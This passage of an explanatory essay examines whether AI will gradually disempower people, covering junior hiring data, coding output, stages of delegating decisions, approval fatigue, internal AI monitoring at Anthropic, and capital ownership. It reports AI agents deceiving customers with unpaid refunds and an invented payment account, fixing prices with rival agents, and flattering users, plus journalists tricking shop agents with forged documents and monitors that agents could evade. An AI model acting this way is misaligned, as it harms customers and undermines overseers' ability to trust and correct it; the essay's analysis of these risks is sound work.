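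The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, and ChatGPT didn't come out until that November. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, finds that hiring of young workers dropped suddenly at ChatGPT's release, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. It is hard to explain such an immediate drop by AI doing the work, since ten months later fewer than 4 per cent of firms said they used AI, but some employers may have hired less because they expected AI to do more. Tucker also attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to interest rates.

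Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for remote work reduces their estimate only from 18 points to 15. They also find slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come largely from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements. Payroll records are better evidence of who has a job, but Lambert and Schindler's data cover four countries and far more employers.

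Forked Lightning suggests that both explanations are partly right, because remote work split junior jobs into separate digital tasks that AI could then take over. If so, there may be no clean way to separate the effects of remote work from those of AI.

Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Rost and Stephany cite research on 110 economies that found a relative decline in job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI, but advertisements for junior posts did not fall significantly more than those for senior ones. In Germany, the link between AI exposure and young people's employment is statistically insignificant once researchers account for remote work and the recession.

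Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of juniors over the next two years and, to a lesser extent, of experienced workers. This contradicted Rost and Stephany's prediction that demand for experienced workers would rise because firms would want them to supervise the machines. In an experiment within the same survey, managers were much less willing to use AI in place of a junior if the work required judgement and knowledge of its context.

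Some of these managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Among firms whose revenue was falling and likely to fall further, 42 per cent expected AI to reduce junior hiring, compared with 28.5 per cent of firms with no clear revenue trend. Companies that announce layoffs and attribute them to AI may also have made those cuts without it.

### Why more code has not meant much more software

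Programming is the office work that AI has changed most, so AI's effects on output should show up there first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave them a year to double the number of pull requests they completed (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before they take effect). The company paid for as much AI as the developers wanted.

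It reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the requests became larger. AI accounts for a rise of 46 per cent by a more cautious method, which compares each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months. Developers were active on only about one more day a month, so longer hours explain little of the increase.

But the number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the amount of code, and the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company did not have to undo changes more often, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was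 worth.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

A large increase in coding can produce a much smaller increase in finished software, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go on writing code and 64 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours, the release takes 77, and the team can ship 30 per cent more. Even if coding took no time, the team could ship only 56 per cent more, because the other 64 hours would remain. Those remaining tasks are the weak links that Jones describes. Downloads are limited further because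 users have limited time and extra programs compete for the same people.

Old software is another obstacle. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories started since 2022. The estimated gain in older ones was only 12 per cent, and that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

For now, this supports the view that human work will remain valuable, because people still do the slow parts. But that could change. When human reviewers at the same company could not keep up with the machines, the company gave much of the reviewing to other machines instead of slowing the work down. The pattern may be fairly general. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers public code from 224 organisations, finds that human review tends to fall as signs of automation increase. If machines learn to do the work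 in the other 64 hours well, small gains in output could quite suddenly become large ones.

### Physical work

Premise 2 also requires machines that can build, clean, repair and care for people. Companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025*. About 4.7 million were in operation worldwide, or one for every 1,700 people. Most repeat a programmed movement, such as a weld, in a workspace that engineers have arranged for them.

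Humanoid robots are meant to work in places designed for people, but their first paid jobs have been narrow. In 2024 the logistics company GXO began paying for Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, to carry plastic bins in a warehouse in Georgia. Figure, another manufacturer, says its humanoids loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at a BMW factory in South Carolina before it retired them in November 2025. Both jobs involve moving standard objects between known places. They don't suggest that a robot could replace a plumber, who works in a different room every day.

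The payroll data are consistent with this. The occupations least exposed to AI include manual labour, cleaning and many healthcare jobs, and young people's employment in them has grown by about a tenth since late 2022. That growth has offset most of the loss in exposed jobs, leaving total employment at ages 22 to 25 about 2 per cent lower. Robots have not taken away the option of moving into less exposed work, though someone who hoped to be an accountant and becomes a cleaner instead is still worse off.

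### Telling disruption from marginalisation

New technology has always destroyed some jobs, so losses in exposed occupations fit both an ordinary transition and the early stages of what premise 2 describes. These indicators would help to separate them:

| Indicator | Ordinary disruption | Marginalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share and real wages | Wages fall in some occupations and rise in others; the labour share settles | The labour share keeps falling while real wages fall in most occupations |
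| Pay in jobs machines cannot do | Holds up or rises | Falls as displaced people crowd into them |
| Experienced workers | Keep their jobs and pay | Lose ground as beginners did |
| New firms and occupations | Eventually hire many people | Grow with very few employees |
| Physical work | Continues to absorb people | Shrinks as general-purpose robots spread |

The first row's combination of a falling share and falling wages matters more than either one alone. A falling share could mean that people are becoming unneeded without becoming poor, as in Restrepo's model, and falling wages without a falling share could come from a recession.

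The effect of new firms on employment is the hardest to judge early. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before job creation, because existing firms cut work immediately while new firms take years to hire. A few years of job losses would therefore be weak evidence that human work is losing its value. It would be more worrying if new firms continued to employ few people even as their sales grew, because new firms were an important source of replacement jobs in earlier transitions.

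Healthy wages are also only limited reassurance, because in Korinek and Suh's example pay peaks just before it collapses. Pay in the jobs that displaced people move into, such as care work and the building trades, may be an earlier warning sign than the national average, because the extra workers would push it down first.

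## How decisions pass from people to machines

Machines can do work without making the decisions, although Premise 3 holds that once they do the work, they also come to make the decisions. A washing machine, for example, does nearly all the work of laundry but decides nothing its owner cares about. How far people stay in charge of more capable machines depends on which choices they keep for themselves.

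### Four stages of delegation

Suppose the hammer factory has a department that buys steel, handles and packaging. It could hand over its work in four stages:

1. **Doing a task.** The machine collects quotations and fills in forms. A buyer compares the offers and chooses one.
2. **Recommending.** The machine ranks the offers and gives its reasons. The buyer still has the alternatives in front of her and makes the choice.
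3. **Deciding with approval.** The machine chooses the supplier, quantity and price. The order goes out when a manager clicks "approve".
4. **Deciding alone.** The machine places orders within a budget, and the manager sees the monthly total.

At the first three stages, no steel arrives unless a human acts, so people formally have the same power in all three. But using that power takes more effort by stage 3. A buyer at stage 1 has to form an opinion to do her job. A manager at stage 3 can approve an order with one click, but rejecting it means noticing that something is wrong, working out a better order, and holding up production in the meantime.

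Even at stage 4 the owner may remain in control, because he can change the budget, rehire the buyers or install a different system. A firm can also be at different stages for different decisions. It might let software buy screws unsupervised while its directors decide whether to make power tools. Premise 3 therefore also requires that delegation spread to the large decisions and that people lose the ability to take those decisions back.

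### How approval becomes a formality

Suppose the system at stage 3 divides the factory's purchases into 960 small orders a day to catch low prices. A proper check takes ten minutes, so a manager working eight hours can check 48 orders. If she has to approve all 960, she has 30 seconds for each.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe approval fatigue, in which people who face a stream of requests usually stop paying close attention to what they approve. An AI agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them. Experienced programmers who oversee such agents take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

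More time would not fully solve the problem, because people also give too much weight to a machine's advice. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, the radiologists agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct rating in only about 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in about 45 per cent. In another experiment that year, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because AI tended to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of those without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it.

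Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that combining people with a machine tended to improve the result when people alone did better than the machine, but to worsen it when the machine alone did better. In the second case, a firm that cares only about accuracy would have a reason to remove even a careful and rested human approver. However, the experiments mostly used tasks with a correct answer. A machine's accuracy does not settle choices about what the firm's goals should be, such as a buyer's refusal to deal with a supplier that mistreats its workers.

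Skill also fades without practice. Mitchell and colleagues trace this point to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, doctors found at least one growth in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before they began using AI to help, and in 22 per cent of those they performed without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than the AI may have caused part of the fall.

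Employers can counteract this if they are willing to spend the time. One law firm found that its junior lawyers were learning less because AI wrote the first drafts, so it had them correct the drafts with senior lawyers, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*.

Whether a firm keeps its approver also depends on what she costs. Suppose the hammer factory spends $10 million a year on materials, and waiting for approval raises the bill by 1 per cent because cheap offers expire. The manager's salary is $80,000, so she costs the factory $180,000 a year in salary and delays. If she catches mistakes worth $250,000 a year, the owner should keep her. If the system improves until she catches only $50,000 worth, he saves $130,000 a year by moving to stage 4, and a rival who has already moved can undercut him. The owner ignores any harm to suppliers or neighbours because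 he does not pay for it.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in a study of Anthropic's staff, AI agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, they would finish the same sessions in a fifth of the time. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The waiting shows that people there still make many of the decisions, and that the company could gain a lot if they made fewer.

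### From doing to supervising

In most companies the change has been more modest. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises an MIT study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where these companies used generative AI, workers moved from carrying out a process to overseeing it. At the investment firm MFS, for example, staff used to collect answers from experts across the company when a prospective client asked for a proposal. The firm wanted AI to write the first draft from already approved material and a human expert to correct the draft. Some customer service staff now supervise a chatbot's conversations with customers.

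Armstrong and Shah compare this with the machinist who once worked a mill by hand and later supervised a computer-controlled one. They found no consistent effect on the skills workers needed. Some supervisors had tedious material to check, while others had to interpret and troubleshoot, which takes more expertise. Companies facing similar problems also made different choices, which suggests that competition leaves managers some discretion. But the interviews took place between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, so they provide little evidence about the agents that companies adopted in 2026. Google helped fund the research.

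Businesses that build Claude into their software delegate more than people who chat with it. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77 per cent of these business uses as handing over a task, compared with about half of the uses in its chat product. A company can hand over a task without giving up the decisions involved, for example by automating the sorting of invoices but still having a person approve every payment.

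Software has also begun to supervise people. In 2019 The Verge published documents showing that software in Amazon's warehouses tracked each worker's pace and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, although Amazon said that supervisors could override it. In an OECD survey of managers in six countries, published in 2025, more than a quarter of those whose firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff said they could not easily follow its logic. As in *Manna*, the power here belongs mostly to the people who use the software. Such supervision becomes evidence for premise 3 when managers can no longer explain or change the software's decisions.

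Uber dismissed several drivers after its software flagged them for fraud, and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human contribution had been little more than symbolic. The distinction between stages 3 and 4 mattered in court because European data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone.

### How much of its own research an AI company delegates

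Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on delegation inside a single company. Its index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

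Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess work done by AI carries risks. The word "leads" can mislead, because the scale measures how much of a task the AI completes, not who decides which tasks are worth doing. If a researcher asks Claude to test an idea and then drops it because she finds the results dull, she has made the most important decision.

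METR's outside review of Anthropic supports a cautious reading. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that researchers at Anthropic use its models mainly as assistants. METR nevertheless estimates that by October 2026 the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80 per cent of the present speed-up to using AI in research, though this share is very uncertain. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR thinks AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

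If the estimate is roughly right, a developer that kept its researchers from delegating would fall behind quickly, as premise 3 requires. But the speed-up came while people were still choosing what to work on, so it doesn't show that delegating those choices too would make a company faster. A measure of delegated decisions would bear more directly on the premise. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's role in major corporate decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).

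### Decisions people hand over in private

People also give decisions to machines when no rival is pressing them to. *Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Because conversations seldom show what people did afterwards, the paper mainly measures the potential for each kind of harm.

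Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually Claude had agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and less often it had made something up. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and appeared to send its replies word for word.

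Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they seemed to regret something they had done, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice rarely come back to say so.

The counts of severe cases are approximate. Claude itself classified the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level is enough to confuse a moderate case with a severe one.

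Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The data cover only conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so a change in who gives feedback could explain part of the increase. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which gives companies competing for users a reason to offer more of the same. People may therefore give up some decisions because they like the result, even without pressure from rivals. However, a person who lets Claude write her messages can still stop whenever she wants, and few of these cases concern decisions that affect anyone outside the user's own circle.

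### Machines left to run a shop

A few experiments have gone straight to stage 4. In one, in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that would have cost about $15, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and once promised to deliver goods in person, which it could not do.

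Newer models did better later that year and largely stopped making weekly losses. Anthropic had also added a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal then tried a version of the shop in their newsroom. They talked the shopkeeper into giving its stock away and used forged board documents to get around the chief executive. The second agent did not help much because the same trick worked on both, and the business lost hundreds of dollars.

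In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, an AI agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. It had been told to do whatever it took. Its methods included promising a customer a refund that it never paid and fixing prices with competing agents, an offence for which a human shopkeeper could go to prison.

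The early failures are weak evidence that machines cannot run businesses, because results improved greatly within a year and developers have released stronger models since. The misconduct is harder to dismiss, because the machine running the simulated shop made its owner richer at the expense of customers, and an owner who looked only at the bank balance would have had no reason to take the business back.

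### Why people might keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict instead that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI, which includes deciding what it should do and checking that it does so. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and other general technologies that took decades to change how people worked. Industrial machines changed manual work in a similar way to the change they predict. A crane operator, for example, decides where the load goes while the crane lifts it.

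Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control an AI system without approving its every action. Engineers can give the system only the access it needs, monitor it, audit its results and build in circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to want such controls, because a system nobody can control makes too many expensive mistakes. On this view, competition encourages companies to supervise their systems, at least where customers can see the mistakes and the company has to pay for them.

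The law often makes companies pay for their machines' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Customers can also press companies to keep human staff. Klarna, a payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, but a year later it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

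Neither legal liability nor customers' demand for human contact guarantees that a human decides. A company that fears lawsuits might hire someone to sign what the machine produces and take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Klarna's customers wanted to talk to a person, but that person might still read out whatever the software had decided. Liability works best when harm is visible and traceable to one company, and it does little about the combined effect of thousands of firms each delegating a bit more.

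Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues partly because they doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion. If they are right, a human supervisor will still catch enough mistakes to justify her salary. But if machines come to judge such things much better than people do, keeping the manager in the hammer factory will reduce profit, and her employer will need some other reason to keep her.

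### Supervision at scale

Suppose the factory's manager stops clicking through 960 orders a day and properly checks 48 of them, chosen at random. If a fault affects one order in twenty, she has a 91 per cent chance of finding an example on the first day. She would probably learn less by glancing at every order for 30 seconds. If the fault affects one in 10,000, a bad order goes out about every ten days and she catches one in twenty of those, so she needs about 200 working days on average to find the first. For rare and expensive mistakes, a spending limit that the software cannot exceed works better. People who set such limits, check a sample properly and can stop the system have real control over it even if they never see most of its decisions, much as ministers have control over tax offices.

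Anthropic already supervises by exception on a much larger scale. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect, blocking about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, so a human sees about one transcript in every one to two million.

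Whether those 50 cases amount to control depends on how well the monitors choose them. A minister's auditors are people with their own careers and consciences, and they are unlikely to all miss the same thing. Monitors built from similar models might well miss the same problems as the agents they watch, and OpenAI's monitors had a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. Outside inspection reduces reliance on the monitors. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from other organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'.

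For now, people at the leading AI companies do seem to supervise the machines, but less closely than the phrase "human oversight" suggests. They set the goals, and OpenAI's pauses showed that they can stop the machines. But routine approval at high volume is closer to an appearance of control. People are most at risk of losing the ability to take the work back, because that depends on having people who still know how to do it. CBS News quotes Mitchell's worry that when something goes wrong, there may be no human left who can fix it.

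Mitchell and colleagues recommend building pauses into the software to make people think, rotating supervisors before they tire, and adopting procedures that keep up their skills. The hammer factory could have its buyers place a tenth of the orders by hand. That would cost money every year and pay off only if the system failed, so an owner whose rivals had dropped the practice would be tempted to drop it too.

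## Whether owning the machines keeps humans in control

The hammer factory's owner may have handed over every decision about orders and prices, but he still receives the profits and can sell the business. The strongest economic objection to premise 4 starts from this fact. People don't need to work if they own the capital, because they can live on its income as landlords live on rent. AI advisers can choose their investments for them.

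High returns make it easier to replace a wage with investment income. Someone who earns $60,000 a year needs $1.2 million to replace her wage if investments return 5 per cent, but only $300,000 if they return 20 per cent, as they might if machines were expanding the economy quickly. She wouldn't have to understand that economy to invest in it. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models how fast AI might improve, compares AI advisers to the venture capitalists who already invest other people's money. He thinks the arrangement would fail only if the advisers were badly misaligned with their clients.

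### Who owns the capital now

Many people have nothing to invest. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Shares in public companies are much more concentrated than other wealth:

| American households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1 per cent | 54 per cent |
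| Next 9 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Next 40 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Poorest half | 1 per cent |

Real estate, mostly people's own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. A cheap house contributes nothing to building or running machines, so its owner has little to sell in an automated economy.

Some of the fastest-growing firms are also closed to small investors. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of secret technology, which outsiders cannot value and which loses value if a firm publishes the details. When they wrote, in December 2025, the Sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in the AI company xAI, but an American could not buy one through a retirement account. Such barriers would also keep out most machines,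 so they favour some humans over others but don't in themselves move wealth from humans to machines.

### The rival outcome: a few human owners

Trammell, an economist, and the podcaster Patel argue that even if owners kept control of their machines, inequality among humans would grow almost without limit. In the past, they say, the number of workers limited the return on capital. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so when the rich bought more equipment, the return on it fell and wages rose. A machine that can swing the hammer itself removes this limit. Nearly all income would then go to owners, and those who saved the most would grow steadily richer relative to everyone else.

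For example, one family could have $300,000, earn 20 per cent a year and spend all its earnings, while another has $30 million, earns the same return and spends a tenth of its earnings. The richer family starts out 100 times as wealthy as the other, and after twenty years it is about 2,700 times as wealthy.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to about 0.95 even if rich and poor saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. In practice the rich save at a higher rate and earn higher returns. New entrepreneurs now displace some old fortunes, but that would stop once the entrepreneurs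 were machines that the rich already owned.

This would be an extreme form of power concentration. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) includes the same advantage of early wealth in its model as an assumption. One number in the model sets how strongly a household's wealth on the day AI arrives determines its share of the machines' labour. If the number is zero, every household gets an equal share, and if it is high, small differences among the richest households become large ones.

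Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* focuses on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Trammell and Patel agree that labour's share of income could even rise if people remained a bottleneck. *Dos Capital*, by the blogger Zvi, accepts that their conclusion follows but objects to three of their unstated assumptions: that humans keep most of the capital, that they can make sensible decisions about it when machines outthink them, and that everyone respects their property. If any of these fails, the descendants of today's billionaires lose out along with everyone else.

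### How the landowners lost their place

The blogger Beren disputes the first two of these assumptions in the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. It compares humans who live off machines to the landed aristocracy just before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital, which was land, and controlled politics. The new economy needed enormous investment in factories, canals and railways, which should have favored people who already had capital. Yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocrats had become minor figures, in many countries without violence.

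Beren thinks the landowners failed partly because the main form of capital changed from land to factories. Factories earned far more than fields, so industrialists who began with little overtook the landowners. In theory, a landowner could have sold his estate and invested across the whole economy, as an index fund does. But outsiders had little chance to buy into the new firms that produced most of the growth, because many of these firms started with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits.

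Landowners also didn't know what to charge industrialists. Suppose a field yields a tenant farmer $1,000 a year more than he needs to live on. The landlord knows this and can set a rent that takes nearly all of it. Now suppose a factory on the same field would earn $50,000. The landlord has no way of knowing this, and other landlords nearby will offer a site for little more than the farm rent, so the industrialist keeps most of the difference. Beren expects human investors to be in the landlord's position when they deal with businesses that AI systems design and run.

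Human owners would also find it hard to supervise their businesses. Shareholders seldom understand a company as well as its managers do, and someone with a tiny stake in thousands of companies has little reason to try. Beren therefore thinks humans could lose practical control well before they lost ownership.

The comparison with the aristocrats has weaknesses. The people who displaced them were allowed to own factories, while machines currently own nothing, so a gain that one human investor misses goes to another human, such as the founder. Aristocrats also had no advisers who understood steelmaking better than the steelmakers, whereas today's owners could have machines with that kind of expertise advise them. In Britain, taxes on inherited estates and the extension of the vote also weakened the landowners, so it is hard to tell how much they lost by investing badly.

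Like Barnett, Beren thinks many of the aristocrats' descendants ended up no worse off. The essay predicts the same for humans, who would be far richer than now but control a shrinking part of the economy.

### Whether kings drifted out of power

Jan Kulveit gave the British Crown as another example in an exchange with Davidson. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs duties in the thirteenth century. Early monarchs had a large say in setting these duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide the rates or the spending. Kulveit suggests that firms and governments could likewise collect income in the name of humans who had very little say over it.

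One critic answered that kings were forced to give up their power rather than gradually drifting out of it. The English Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, a later generation overthrew James II, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power knowing what had happened to the others. By this analogy, machines would take some countries by force and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to a sudden takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

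The critic is right about how Parliament won, but Kulveit's example still shows that a title can outlast the power behind it by centuries. If humans still held all the shares, that would therefore be poor evidence that they were in charge.

Persuasion played a part too. The French court read Voltaire, although he mocked people like them, because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. Machine owners might likewise be convinced by machine-written arguments for giving machines more power. They would have an advantage over the French court, though, because wit would no longer be scarce. Even if opponents of giving machines more power paid for only a hundredth of what was written, their side's writing might be just as enjoyable.

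### How a small difference in saving adds up

Humans could also lose their share of wealth without any mistake, swindle or revolt. Suppose they own 99 per cent of everything, and machine-run entities own the other 1 per cent. All wealth earns 20 per cent a year. Humans spend a quarter of their return, so their wealth grows by 15 per cent a year, while the machine-run entities reinvest everything and grow by the full 20. After t years, the human share is

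99 / (99 + (1.2/1.15)ᵗ)

| Years | Human share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 per cent |
| 50 | 92 per cent |
| 108 | 50 per cent |
| 160 | 10 per cent |
| 216 | 1 per cent |

For the first fifty years, hardly anyone would notice the decline in humans' share of wealth. By year 108 humans own only half of all wealth, but that half is about 3.6 million times what they started with, and their spending has grown by the same factor. This is relative disempowerment, at least while machines do not bid for land or energy that people need. No real economy could grow like this for a century without running short of something, so the table is an illustration, not a forecast.

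How long humans would keep the majority depends heavily on growth and thrift. With returns of 5 per cent and the same spending habits, they would keep it for about 384 years. If returns were 20 per cent and humans spent only a twentieth of them, they would keep it for about 550 years.

Beren reaches a similar result with a different argument. If existing owners capture 99 per cent of the new wealth in each economic generation, and new wealth soon far exceeds the old, their share halves after 69 generations. Beren thinks that existing owners today probably capture less than half. If they captured half, their share would fall to 3 per cent after five generations. In today's economy, however, the wealth they don't capture goes to other people.

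Both calculations therefore assume that machines can own wealth, or can control it so completely that ownership makes no difference. They also assume that machines have some savings. Competition among copies of AI systems might push their pay down to what it costs to run them, leaving nothing to save. But some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, and use the surplus to grow. A human owner could also deliberately provide the first 1 per cent by leaving money to a trust that machines managed.

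The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. A tax that took a quarter of the machine-run entities' returns would stop the decline. So would extending a US rule for charitable foundations, which must normally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. Humans in the example spend 5 per cent of theirs, so if machine-run entities had to do the same, both would grow at the same rate and the human share would stay at 99 per cent. Zvi doubts that any law could define what counts as spending, since an entity might buy more computers and call that consumption.

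### Whether machines should be able to own things

Some legal scholars want to give machines a legal form through which they could hold property. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. By contrast, Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate identifying the A-corp, and a public register would name its human owner.

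The main purpose of A-corps is to make AI systems accountable. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so after an accident nobody may know which of them to blame. An A-corp would have money to lose. Whatever its AI managers were trying to achieve, they would need that money to pay for compute, which would give them a reason to obey the law.

As long as the human owner can take out the profits or close the company, an A-corp's assets belong on the human side of the calculation. But Arbel and colleagues expect that some owners might let their AI managers use part of the company's assets for the managers' own goals, as a kind of salary. Money spent that way would belong on the machines' side, even if the register still listed a human as the company's owner.

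In response to the fear of gradual disempowerment, Arbel and colleagues argue that without A-corps, the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money, and voters could ban them from critical sectors or limit their size until they had a record of good behaviour. These measures depend on voters still having power over the government.

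Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Their game-theoretic models suggest that under present law humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, like the ten firms that each do best by replacing their workers. Each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other permanently, even though the conflict would do great damage. An AI system with property and enforceable contracts would have a reason to avoid conflict.

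*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that commerce doesn't require machines to have legal personality, because software already makes trades and negotiates contracts on people's behalf. It adds that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings, whereas a machine with legal personality would be "a personhood without persons".

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four American states that have banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, and reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2. A bill introduced in the Ohio Legislature would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

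Such laws would stop a machine from legally owning anything, but a human director could still approve whatever the company's software proposed, as the manager in the hammer factory did with her 960 orders a day. Humans could then still officially own 100 per cent of wealth while machines decided how to use it.

### Whether anyone would respect human property

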